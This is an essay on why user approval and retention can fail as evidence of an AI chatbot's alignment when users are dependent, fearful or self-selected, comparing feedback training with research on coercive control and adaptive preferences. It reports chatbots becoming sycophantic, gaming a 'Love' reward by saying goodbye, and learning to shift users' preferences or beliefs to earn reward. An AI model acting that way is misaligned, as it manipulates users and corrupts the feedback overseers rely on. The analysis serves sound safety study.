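# When user approval is not evidence of alignment because of dependence or fear

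## What user approval is taken to show

User approval is one of the main kinds of evidence developers have about whether an AI system serves people well. During training, they adjust a model towards answers that people rate favourably, and after release they judge the product by its ratings and by how many people come back. Both uses assume that people approve more of what treats them better, which is usually a fair assumption about customers. Research on abusive relationships describes cases where this assumption fails because dependence or fear leads people to praise, defend or love a partner who treats them badly.

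A traveller gives a hotel five stars the morning after leaving. The hotel has no hold over the traveller, who has plenty of other hotels to choose from and could have left one star without consequence. By contrast, a woman might tell a visiting police officer that her husband is a good man while he listens from the next room, with the tenancy and the bank cards in his name. She may be telling the truth, but she would have strong reasons to say the same thing if he were cruel, so the officer learns very little. Her *exit cost*, meaning what a person loses or suffers by leaving a relationship or a product, is very high, while the traveller's is close to zero. *Dependence* is the state in which losing the other party would cause great emotional or practical hardship, however good or bad the treatment.

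An *approval signal* is anything a user says or does that someone reads as a favourable verdict on the system, such as a thumbs-up, a rating, praise, declared affection, or coming back. *Alignment* here means the degree to which an AI system acts in its user's interests, as that user would judge them with good information and freedom to leave, though the term has wider meanings in AI research. An approval signal is a *valid signal* of alignment if users are noticeably more likely to give it when the system treats them well than when it treats them badly. If 95 per cent of users praise an app, the figure is informative only if markedly fewer would praise it under bad treatment, and no satisfaction survey of the existing app measures how many would.

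### How ratings change a model

A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned to predict text. Developers then shape its behaviour, partly through training on feedback, which makes it produce more of what people rate favourably. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, scores its responses, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

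The scores have to come from somewhere, and asking people to read every response would be slow and expensive. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and build a second model to predict the rest. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators saw a character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and ranked the replies by how engaging they were. Meta then fitted a *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model) to those choices. It gives every reply a score. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

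P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If two replies have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the choices people made. The preference model can then score new replies without a human, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies that score higher.

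The formula raises a reply's score when people choose it, whether they chose it because it was accurate or because it flattered them. It has no term for anyone's interests. Training can therefore unintentionally introduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

Developers check whether the preference model has gone wrong, but what they can detect depends on what they check it against. In one of Meta's releases, the model's predicted win rate on user conversations jumped to 70.7 per cent, while the measured depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team concluded that it had optimised too hard for an unreliable prediction, and capped the predicted win rate at 65 per cent for later versions. That is a sensible fix for a gap between predicted and real approval, but it would not reveal a gap between real approval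 and the user's interests, because the model was measured against engagement. Meta ran separate safety checks for harmful content and mistaken refusals.

### Whose ratings, and how much they still count

Some ratings come from paid annotators who follow written guidelines, and others from the product's own users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for using users' ratings because annotators' priorities may differ from users'. Their team at Meta trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users leave on roughly one message in a thousand. They combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. With the heaviest weighting on Love, heart reactions rose by 28 per cent in a live test, but the chatbot also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a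 heart as they end a conversation, so replies that said goodbye earned a higher reward.

Dependence is more likely to affect users' ratings than annotators'. Flattery can sway an annotator, but an annotator has had little chance to become attached to that particular chatbot and would lose nothing if it disappeared. A user who talks to the same character every night is rating something they may badly want to keep. Han and colleagues found that Love reactions clustered in areas such as bonding with the AI and personal writing, and that training on them raised the reaction rate most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These findings don't show that the users were dependent, but they do mean that a reward based on Love reactions draws heavily on the conversations where dependence is most plausible.

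Human feedback is no longer the only guide in training. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, publishes a long statement of the values it wants the model to have, and Fortune (2026) reports that the model critiques and revises its own responses against these principles during training. Yet Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, write that human feedback still plays "a central role", even though developers now also generate training data from written specifications. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability document released with the model in July 2026, still has a section on crowd workers.

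Training can also combine written principles with user ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which apologised for an update that had relied too heavily on short-term feedback, OpenAI explained that it taught its models to apply its principles partly through users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also measures user approval after training. Before a release, it gives the candidate model to a small share of users and compares their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. A company could therefore train entirely on AI graders and still let user approval decide which model to ship.

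### Ratings, return visits and time spent

A *companion app* is a product whose chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Its makers have no answer key against which to mark a conversation, so they rely on satisfaction metrics, the figures by which a product team judges success. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out the ones in use at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots as friends, mentors or fictional characters:

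- mean conversation length, the average number of user messages per session;
- retry rate, the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to write again;
- star rating, from one to four, which the app requests for 5 per cent of replies;
- retention, the share of users who are active a given number of days after their first conversation, typically thirty.

"Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users" openly states its assumption that users who find a chatbot's replies captivating will probably talk for longer and come back. Chai therefore trained a reward model to favour replies after which people kept talking. Using the model to choose replies lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention by more than 30 per cent.

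Other teams measure much the same things, and each checks one approval signal against another. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on chat AIs, concedes that retention may not match what a developer wants to know, and adds the average time spent per visiting user. Meta's team used "breadth", the average share of days on which a user engages at all, and "depth", the amount of engagement among users who engage. Han and colleagues chose the Love reaction partly because it correlated with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of Love reactions on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

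Businesses have decent reasons to read return visits as proof of value. Software logs them automatically for every user, whereas surveys reach only those willing to answer. Return visits also track revenue, and what people do is often better evidence than what they say on a form. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but keeps return visits, which it treats as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". That seems right for somebody who wants help with a lab report and could as easily use a rival product. It is less obviously right for somebody who comes back because staying away has become hard, and a retention figure does not distinguish between the two. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explicitly does, saying that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for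 real value and not from compulsion.

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot named Ash, has given the fullest defence of retention. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, explain why they used next-day return as their main measure instead of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They argue that surveys burden users and miss those who drop out, and that nobody benefits from a service they have abandoned. They also cite a finding that Ash users who engaged more improved more on the PHQ-9. This finding connects retention to something outside approval, but it is only an association. People may keep using the app because they are getting better, so a change to the chatbot that brings more people back may not help them get better.

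The company's own later work gives a reason for caution. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) rewarded a chatbot in simulated conversations for different user behaviours. Rewarding it solely for getting the user to agree produced 95 per cent of the gain in predicted retention that their full mix of 26 signals achieved. Chatbots that pursued agreement and similar reactions also drew shorter messages and less expressed distress from users, and the researchers thought the fall in distress showed people disclosing less rather than feeling better. The users were simulated and retention was predicted by a model, but the model agreed with live experiments on the direction of change in 86 per cent of the comparisons where both showed a clear effect, so the result deserves some weight. A team that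 tracked only retention would have had little reason to reject the agreement-only version, although Slingshot did not release it and screens candidates for sycophancy.

### Coercive control and the law

Researchers who study abuse within couples have faced a similar problem for decades, since a partner who stays and speaks warmly of the relationship may still be in danger. *Coercive control* is a pattern of isolation, monitoring, threat and regulation of daily life by which one person dominates another, with or without violence. The forensic social worker Evan Stark gave the idea its best-known form in *Coercive Control* (2007). Drawing on court records and interviews, he described men who logged what their partners ate and dictated how they dressed, spoke and worked. He argued that the wrong lies more in the loss of liberty than in any injury. In an interview for the film *Power and Control*,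 he compared it to hostage-taking in which the victim has nowhere to escape to, because the home is the place of confinement. The concept is loosely defined, and Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, point to earlier versions from 1979 onwards and to a review that found 22 different definitions.

England and Wales made such behaviour a crime in section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*. The prosecution must prove that:

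- the defendant repeatedly or continuously engaged in controlling or coercive behaviour towards another person;
- the two had a personal connection at the time, as partners, former partners, relatives or parents of the same child;
- the behaviour had a serious effect on the other person;
- the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

A "serious effect" means that the victim either feared violence on at least two occasions or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially harmed their usual daily activities. The maximum sentence is five years. In cases that don't involve fear of violence, defendants have a defence if they both believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and behaved reasonably in all the circumstances.

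Neither a complaint from the victim nor the victim's opinion of the relationship is an element of the offence of controlling or coercive behaviour. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, warns that victims can seem to collude or consent, which may be a way of coping or of reducing the risk to themselves and their children. It tells prosecutors to consider from the outset whether they could proceed without the victim's support, and lists other evidence such as bank records, messages and changes in routine. The UK government's *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), guidance for the police and other agencies, notes that a victim may not appear distressed. It also explains that people stay because of housing, money, children, a lack of support elsewhere, or the belief, often correct, that leaving would be more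 dangerous; a product team would count users who stayed for such reasons as retained.

The victim's word still matters in law, because fear and distress are states of mind and the victim is usually the best witness to them. Louise Taylor observes in *Legal recognition of coercive control* that the offence is hard to prove when a victim withdraws support. But section 76 is concerned with the effects on a person's life, whether or not that person would call the treatment good.

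*Traumatic bonding*, or trauma bonding, is a strong attachment to an abuser. Researchers attribute it to unequal power combined with abuse that alternates with kindness, though how well studies in people and animals support this explanation is a separate question. Unlike praise given under threat, the affection may be entirely sincere.

Section 76 applies to people, but the comparison is useful even if a chatbot does not resemble an abuser. A company that means no harm can still build a product that users find hard to leave, and their ratings would then lose their value as evidence. Under what conditions does approval stop being evidence of good treatment, and do those conditions occur between people and AI systems?

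## Theory: how dependence and fear make approval uninformative

Fear, dependence and selection can each make approval almost as likely under bad treatment as under good. Fear changes what people say but not what they feel, so a frightened wife may praise a husband who mistreats her. Dependence also changes what people feel. Someone who badly needs another person's care is relieved whenever it returns and dreads losing it, and so may sincerely praise a person who treats them badly. Selection changes who answers, since people who have left no longer give ratings, so a bad app may get glowing reviews from its remaining users.

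### How much an approval is worth

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of approval under good treatment divided by the chance of approval under bad treatment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, uses it as a multiplier:

odds of good treatment after an approval = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 4 turns even odds into odds of four to one, or an 80 per cent chance, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged even if the praise is enthusiastic.

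The numbers in the table are invented. In this example, an observer starts with even odds that a product treats its users well. "Free" users are those who can leave easily and lose nothing by complaining.

| Who gives the rating | Approve if treated well | Approve if treated badly | Likelihood ratio | Chance of good treatment after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free users | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
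| Dependent users | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 | about 51% |
| Half of each | 87.5% | 55% | about 1.6 | about 61% |

Dependent users approve more often than free users whether the product is good or bad, so raw satisfaction scores can rank a bad product above a good one. A bad product with only dependent users would score 90 per cent, while a good product with only free users would score 80.

A complaint from a dependent user is stronger evidence than praise. These users disapprove 10 per cent of the time under bad treatment and 5 per cent under good treatment, so a complaint is twice as likely when treatment is bad. One complaint therefore raises the probability of bad treatment from 50 to about 67 per cent. If users judge independently, one complaint outweighs twelve approvals combined.

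A team with thousands of ratings could compare two versions by testing them on similar users, since the version that treats users better should score higher. Among dependent users, though, the gap in approval between good and bad treatment is five points instead of sixty, and a more flattering tone in the worse version might close it.

The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case approval is evidence of bad treatment. This would happen if people praised a partner more warmly the more they feared him. Something similar may happen with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

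### When people hide what they feel

Rulers who want to know whether their subjects support them face much the same problem as a police officer who questions a wife where her husband can hear. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they express openly. *Preference falsification* means expressing a preference that differs from the private one.

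Kuran, an economist, places political positions on a line from 0, the government's programme, to 1, the opposition's. Someone who privately holds position x and publicly declares y receives

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R is the reward or punishment that the declaration brings. N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which is greatest when y equals x. The person ignores any effect on who governs, because one voice makes almost no difference. Kuran then assumes that everyone declares for one side or the other, and that R is higher for backing a side that seems to have more supporters. While the opposition looks small, only people who detest the government speak against it. Once a few more do so, the punishment for speaking out shrinks, the next most discontented may join them, and the government's apparent support can collapse quickly.

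The model could explain why well-placed observers were so wrong about Iran. A CIA study in September 1977 judged the Shah's position very secure, sixteen months before his fall. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately expected the Shah to survive. Kuran later applied the model to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of their governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising. Surprise alone does not prove that the discontent already existed, since some people may have changed their minds as events unfolded.

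When the penalty for disloyalty is large enough, people declare support regardless of how they feel, so the likelihood ratio of a public declaration falls to 1. Their private feelings would still be good evidence, and a secret ballot could in principle reveal them.

### When the feelings themselves change

A secret ballot would not help with people who sincerely approve. *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) starts from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Keeping the grapes from him then appears to do him no harm, but he stopped wanting them only because he could not have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way *adaptive preferences* and asks why satisfying them should be the test of a just society. Adaptation lowers what a person hopes for, while dependence raises what they stand to lose, but either can make someone sincerely content with poor treatment.

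In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health ill or indifferent. Only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. If not complaining counts as approval, 54.4 per cent of the better-off group approved and 97.5 per cent of the worse-off group did, a likelihood ratio of about 0.56. This comparison is rough because the two groups differed in more than their treatment. The survey also could not show whether the widows had stopped minding or had learned not to complain.

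Nussbaum also met women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose discontent had grown as their lives improved. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government programme raised their awareness, they washed more often, kept flies off their food and protested to the local government about water and electricity. Because they were now less content, a satisfaction survey would have made the programme look like a failure.

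Elster's test for whether to trust a want is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If they are, necessity cannot have shaped the want. Nussbaum replies that harmless adaptations also fail this test, such as when a short adult gives up on playing professional basketball. To tell harmful adaptations from harmless ones, she thinks, we need an account of what people are entitled to, such as adequate food and bodily safety. The disagreement matters for AI because a chatbot might gradually cut a user off from friends, and the user might still choose to keep using it while well informed and free to leave. That choice would pass Elster's test, but under Nussbaum's approach we would ask what the user had lost.

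The philosopher Serene Khader warns against reading too much into what people put up with. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference adaptive only if:

- it is inconsistent with basic flourishing;
- it arose in conditions that hinder flourishing;
- the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Observers often mistake making the best of a bad situation for a real preference. Khader gives the example of a woman who risks HIV infection through unprotected sex because she could lose her income and physical safety if she angered her husband. Her choice shows how she ranks the options she has, but not how she would rank better ones. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes the related argument that critics who appeal to adaptive preferences rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is.

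Retention figures are easy to misread in the same way. A lonely person who opens a companion app every night may prefer it to spending the evening alone and still think poorly of it.

### Who is left to answer

Selection can make a survey uninformative even when every respondent is honest and free. Suppose the invented product has 100 users, half of them free and half dependent. Every free user who would have disapproved leaves before the survey. Under good treatment, 90 users remain and about 97 per cent of them approve. Under bad treatment, 60 remain and about 92 per cent approve. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.6 to about 1.06, so the survey is almost as uninformative as one of dependent users alone.

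In this example, return visits would be better evidence than ratings. A user is 1.5 times as likely to stay under good treatment as under bad, which supports Slingshot AI's argument for using retention rather than surveys. But this difference comes entirely from the users who are free to leave. If all 100 users were dependent, they would all stay in either case, so retention would provide no evidence of how well they were treated.

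### Conditions that push the ratio towards 1

Five conditions tend to weaken approval as evidence, mainly by making it more likely under bad treatment:

- Unequal power lets the stronger party reward praise and punish complaint. Even without a threat, people who rely on someone for money or care have reason to stay on good terms with them, and may come to see events as that person does.
- A high exit cost keeps unhappy people in the relationship, so they go on returning and answering surveys. It also gives them a motive to think well of something they cannot easily give up.
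- Isolation from other views removes the standard of comparison. Someone who never hears how other couples live, or how other products behave, has little basis for calling their own treatment bad.
- Alternation of harm and kindness makes the kindness feel like a rescue, so a person questioned during a good spell may be warmer than someone whose partner is steadily kind. *Intermittent reinforcement*, meaning reward that comes unpredictably, also tends to make behaviour persist, and may contribute to traumatic bonding.
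- Observation by the party being rated makes honesty risky if that party can retaliate. Among people who are fond of it, observation can also make criticism feel unkind.

These conditions do more damage together. A tenant with a long lease can write an honest review if the landlord will never see it, and a worker whose manager reads the staff survey can be frank if other jobs are easy to find. A worker who cannot leave the job and whose manager reads every answer cannot be frank.

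Most chatbot users can press the thumbs-down button without fear of punishment, so fear is probably rarer among them than in an abusive home. Difficulty leaving and isolation are more plausible reasons for their approval to be uninformative. A user may have told a companion character things they have told nobody else, and may be unable to take that shared history to another product. How often this happens and how much it changes ratings are empirical questions.

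### When a dependent person's approval still counts

A patient with a chronic illness may depend heavily on her doctor and find it upsetting to switch, but her approval can still be sound evidence because she can tell whether the pain has eased, ask for a second opinion, and complain without the doctor finding out. Her dependence makes her more likely to approve, but it doesn't stop her from noticing bad treatment. If such patients approved of good doctors 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 40 per cent (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be about 2.4, and one approval would raise the chance of good treatment from 50 to 70 per cent.

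How the dependence arose also matters. If the patient came to rely on the doctor after years of treatment that worked, that record is good evidence in itself, even if she would now stay loyal to the doctor through a run of mistakes. Sharma and colleagues similarly count deference as disempowering only when it leads to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions at odds with a person's values.

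Approval may be good evidence on one matter and not on another. The patient is a good judge of whether her doctor listens, but probably not of whether a drug is slowly damaging her kidneys. Likewise, someone who cannot type and dictates every letter to an AI system may depend on it entirely and still know whether the letters say what they meant.

### The charge of paternalism

Telling a woman that her love for her husband is no evidence of how he treats her can sound insulting, because she knows the marriage from the inside and the sceptic does not. Nussbaum voices the objection that feminists often hear: "Who are they to tell real women what is good for them". The insult is worse if the sceptic ignores her praise but accepts her complaints, because then nothing she could say would count in her husband's favour.

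Some philosophers hold that people need good social conditions to be autonomous, which would explain the doubt, since the woman would not be fully autonomous. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that such theories cannot limit paternalism in the unjust conditions where people need protection from it. If the woman has no autonomy, respect for her autonomy cannot restrain a would-be rescuer. Khader also argues that these theories recommend actions that reinforce oppression.

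A better reply is that one can doubt that her approval shows good treatment and still leave every decision to her. The doubt is about her circumstances, not her intelligence, because anyone questioned within earshot of the person who controls the rent would give equally weak evidence. It also does not imply that her husband is cruel. In the invented example, praise from a dependent user leaves the chance of good treatment at 51 per cent, which does not justify a rescue.

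This reply is logically sound, but it gives less protection when people act on the evidence, which is usually why they gather it. A developer who gives dependent users' ratings less weight will train the next chatbot to suit everyone else. The dependent users can still use the app, but they have less say in how it changes, and the changes may hurt them if they love it as it is. Prosecutors who proceed without a victim's support override her wishes more directly. Either action may be right, but justifying it requires other evidence of harm and a separate argument for intervening, not just a showing that someone's praise is weak evidence.

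Sorting people into free and dependent is open to abuse, because whoever does it could dismiss any approval they disliked. The sorting therefore has to rest on facts such as who controls the money, what people would lose by leaving and who can see their answers. Whoever does the sorting has to establish those facts before looking at the ratings. Treating strong affection as proof of dependence would make the theory impossible to refute.

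People's own later judgement offers a partial check. Vasanti, an Indian woman whom Nussbaum interviewed, stayed for years in an abusive marriage, apparently believing that violence was painful but part of a woman's lot. After leaving, she helped other battered women report their husbands to the police. Nussbaum argues that people who learn to read, or to stand up to domestic violence, do not want to go back, and that judgements are more reliable when people are free from intimidation and desperate need. Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) is more permissive, arguing that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and that the person's own appraisal should determine which are good. This respects the person, but dependence can bias the appraisal too, so it is more trustworthy once the pressure has eased. Even then it can be wrong, because someone who has left may be bitter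 or may have adopted the opinions of new friends.

### When an AI system can change the judge

Deciding whose judgement should count is even harder when the system being judged can change that judgement. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Engineers often model an AI system's task as a series of steps in which the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed formula determines the reward. Carroll and colleagues let the formula vary with the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and an action that earns a high reward under one θ may earn a low one under another.

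Designers must then decide which version of the person does the scoring. One option is to score each step by the person's state at that moment:

total reward = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + …

The paper gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but seeing it turns him into a believer, who approves of each later one and awards 100 points for it. By the third step the system is ahead, so its best strategy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

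Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If a system can get a higher average reward after influencing the person than it could without influencing them, then a system that plans far enough ahead will do best by influencing them. Planning only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks right away and loses readers' trust later.

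Scoring a system only by the person's initial views may entrench them. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user approved of at the start could go on encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. Scoring only by the person's final views gives the system the most freedom to influence them, because it is judged only by views it has already shaped. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human feedback resembles scoring by final views, since people judge a response after reading it, when flattery or missing information may already have swayed them.

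The paper compares eight scoring rules and finds that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most protective rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies. Judging a system by what its user would think if well informed and free to leave also means choosing one version of the person over the others, and that choice rests on a value judgement that no number of ratings can supply. The paper's examples are deliberately simple and assume full knowledge of how people's preferences change. They show what training can reward, but not how often real systems influence people in this way.

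Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, suggest that AI systems may reshape emotions as well as opinions. They compare this to how adaptive preferences form, except that the feelings themselves change. The new reactions seem natural to the person, who can no longer easily notice what they have stopped caring about. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment behind it. If it is right, asking affected users how they feel about the product would be a poor way to detect the harm.

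A user can also go wrong while reasoning well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates an ideally rational user trying to work out whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In each round, the user voices an opinion and the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a three-in-five chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it honestly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. The user then updates by Bayes' rule, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

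This user makes the same mistake as a developer who takes a dependent user's praise at face value. An honest report has a likelihood ratio of 3/5 to 2/5, or 1.5. Starting from even odds, a user who treats every report as honest becomes over 99 per cent certain after receiving twelve more reports on one side than the other. But a sycophantic chatbot backs the user's opinion whether or not it is true, so the correct ratio for its report is 1.

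Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. The rate was already significantly higher when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered the rate but did not eliminate the problem, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. Warned users soon recognised a chatbot that flattered them most of the time, but they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between a tenth and a half of the replies were flattering. Selective truths misled warned users more often than made-up claims did, probably because they are harder to detect.

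The simulated users give no ratings and have no other source of information, so we can only infer that false beliefs would lead to approval. The inference is a small one, though, because a user whom a chatbot had made certain of a falsehood would have good reason to rate the chatbot as accurate, even without fearing or needing it.

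## Studies of attachment to an abuser, in people and in animals

Evidence that mistreatment can strengthen affection comes mainly from interviews with women who have left abusive partners and from experiments on infant animals. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be abused, so the human studies compare women whose partners behaved differently. Experimenters can control how they treat rats, but their clearest results come from pups less than two weeks old.

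### How the bond is supposed to form

The Canadian psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed the theory of traumatic bonding in 1981 to explain why some women stay loyal to men who beat them. They thought that neither the woman's personality nor a shortage of money was enough to account for it. Henderson (1994), in *He Loves Me; He Loves Me Not*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University that used the pair's later data, describes the process in roughly these steps:

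1. One partner has more power. The weaker partner comes to think less of herself and feels less able to manage without him, so she depends on him more. He forms an inflated idea of his own power, which widens the gap.
2. The abuse comes in episodes, and kindness often follows. He apologises, promises to change and declares his love.
3. The kindness rewards her twice, because it is pleasant in itself and because it ends the fear that he caused. For a while he also resembles the husband she had hoped for.
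4. If she leaves, the fear fades and she thinks more and more about the good times. Her memory of the abuse changes, and so does her sense of how likely it is to happen again. Dutton and Painter compare the bond to an elastic band that stretches as she moves away and then snaps her back.

The third step relies partly on intermittent reinforcement, which could explain why a woman keeps trying to please a man who is only sometimes kind. This does not by itself explain affection, since a gambler can keep playing a slot machine without being fond of it. To explain the affection, the theory draws on John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory. He held that threat makes people seek out whoever they are attached to, and that the strength of the bond does not depend on how well that person treats them. If a woman turns to her partner when she is frightened, then he may make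 her seek him out by frightening her.

### A test with 75 women

Dutton and Painter (1993), in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners. Fifty of the women had suffered physical violence. They interviewed the women and gave them questionnaires soon after the separation, then assessed them again six months later. They measured each woman's attachment to her former partner, her self-esteem and her symptoms of trauma, and examined possible predictors of these, including the amount of abuse, how intermittent it was, the balance of power, and the woman's own history and finances.

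Henderson describes two of the scales. On one, women rated how far they agreed with 20 statements such as "Without him I have nothing to live for". The other measured intermittency. Each woman rated her partner's behaviour from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive) before, during and after three incidents: the first, the worst and the last. Her intermittency score was the average gap between her "during" and "after" ratings. A change from −5 during an incident to +4 afterwards is a gap of 9, while a change from −5 to −3 is a gap of only 2.

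After six months, attachment had fallen by about 27 per cent. Total abuse, intermittency and differences in power together accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in attachment at that point. Dutton and Painter found that intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors. The most attached women had suffered more physical abuse than the least attached, and their partners had treated them less consistently.

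Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If someone guessed the average attachment score for every woman, their average squared error would equal the variance. If they used the best formula based on abuse, intermittency and power, that figure would shrink by 55 per cent, but the typical error would shrink by only about a third, because the square root of 0.45 is about 0.67. That is still a strong relationship by the standards of psychology. It does not mean that abuse produced 55 per cent of any woman's attachment, or that the theory is true of 55 per cent of women. A formula fitted to 75 people also tends to predict their scores better than it would predict those of another 75.

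This result could arise in several ways without traumatic bonding. The women rated their partners' behaviour from memory, and according to the theory, attached women dwell on the good times. A woman who still loved her partner might rate his apologies +4 where another woman would rate the same ones +1. This would produce a link between intermittency and attachment even if intermittency had no effect. The researchers measured intermittency six months before the final attachment score, but this helps only a little, because women who were more attached at the start also tended to be more attached at the end.

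The intermittency score also rises with kindness. If most women rated the incidents close to −5, their scores would differ mainly because some men were kinder afterwards than others, and it would not be surprising if women missed the kinder men more. Dutton and Painter's theory is the stronger claim that kindness mixed with cruelty creates a stronger attachment than kindness alone. To test it, they would have needed a comparison group of women whose partners were steadily kind.

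The study also could not include women who were still living with their abusers, and it probably reached few who had left for good after the first blow. Nobody measured how much the women had loved their partners before the abuse began, so some of the attachment may have been left over from that time. The 27 per cent fall is also hard to interpret because there was no comparison group of women getting over an ordinary separation.

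*The Battered Woman Syndrome* (1993), a companion paper by Dutton and Painter, reports that women's intermittency scores were unrelated to how predictable the abuse had been. The scores therefore seem to measure how far a man swung between cruelty and kindness, rather than how unpredictable the swings were. Comparisons between abusive relationships and slot machines depend on unpredictability, which this measure does not appear to test.

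### The same women, analysed again

Henderson's thesis re-examines data from 63 of the same 75 women, so it is not an independent test. The thesis mainly covers each woman's general attachment pattern, meaning how she tends to see herself and other people in close relationships. Henderson judged that 87 per cent had a predominantly negative view of themselves, but this could easily be a result of the abuse, since the women had spent an average of more than eleven years with an abusive partner.

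"Preoccupied" women, who think poorly of themselves and well of others, had more trouble letting go. Allowing for the level of abuse, a higher preoccupied rating had a correlation of 0.42 with still loving the partner and wanting him back. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

Henderson found much weaker associations with the abuse itself. Women who had suffered more physical violence were slightly more likely to expect a reconciliation, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation for intermittency was 0.19, which was not statistically significant. Women who had suffered more verbal and emotional abuse tended to feel more distant from their partners. Henderson concluded that no consistent evidence linked abuse to more or less emotional involvement.

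That is hard to reconcile with the 55 per cent figure, because the samples overlap so much. Henderson analysed the predictors one at a time, did not use the separate measure of power and had twelve fewer women, any of which might explain the difference. But if the result depends this much on the choice of analysis, it should be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it heavily.

Henderson's findings on money are more useful for judging return visits. Women with higher incomes were less likely to have tried to get back together with their partners (a correlation of −0.26) but more likely to say that they still loved them and wanted them back (0.25). Anyone who used attempts to return as a measure of love would have concluded that richer women loved their abusers less. Both correlations are weak, and the thesis ran 116 tests without correcting for their number, so either could be due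 to chance. Only four of the 63 women had gone back after six months, whereas Henderson cites rates of 22 to 78 per cent from other research.

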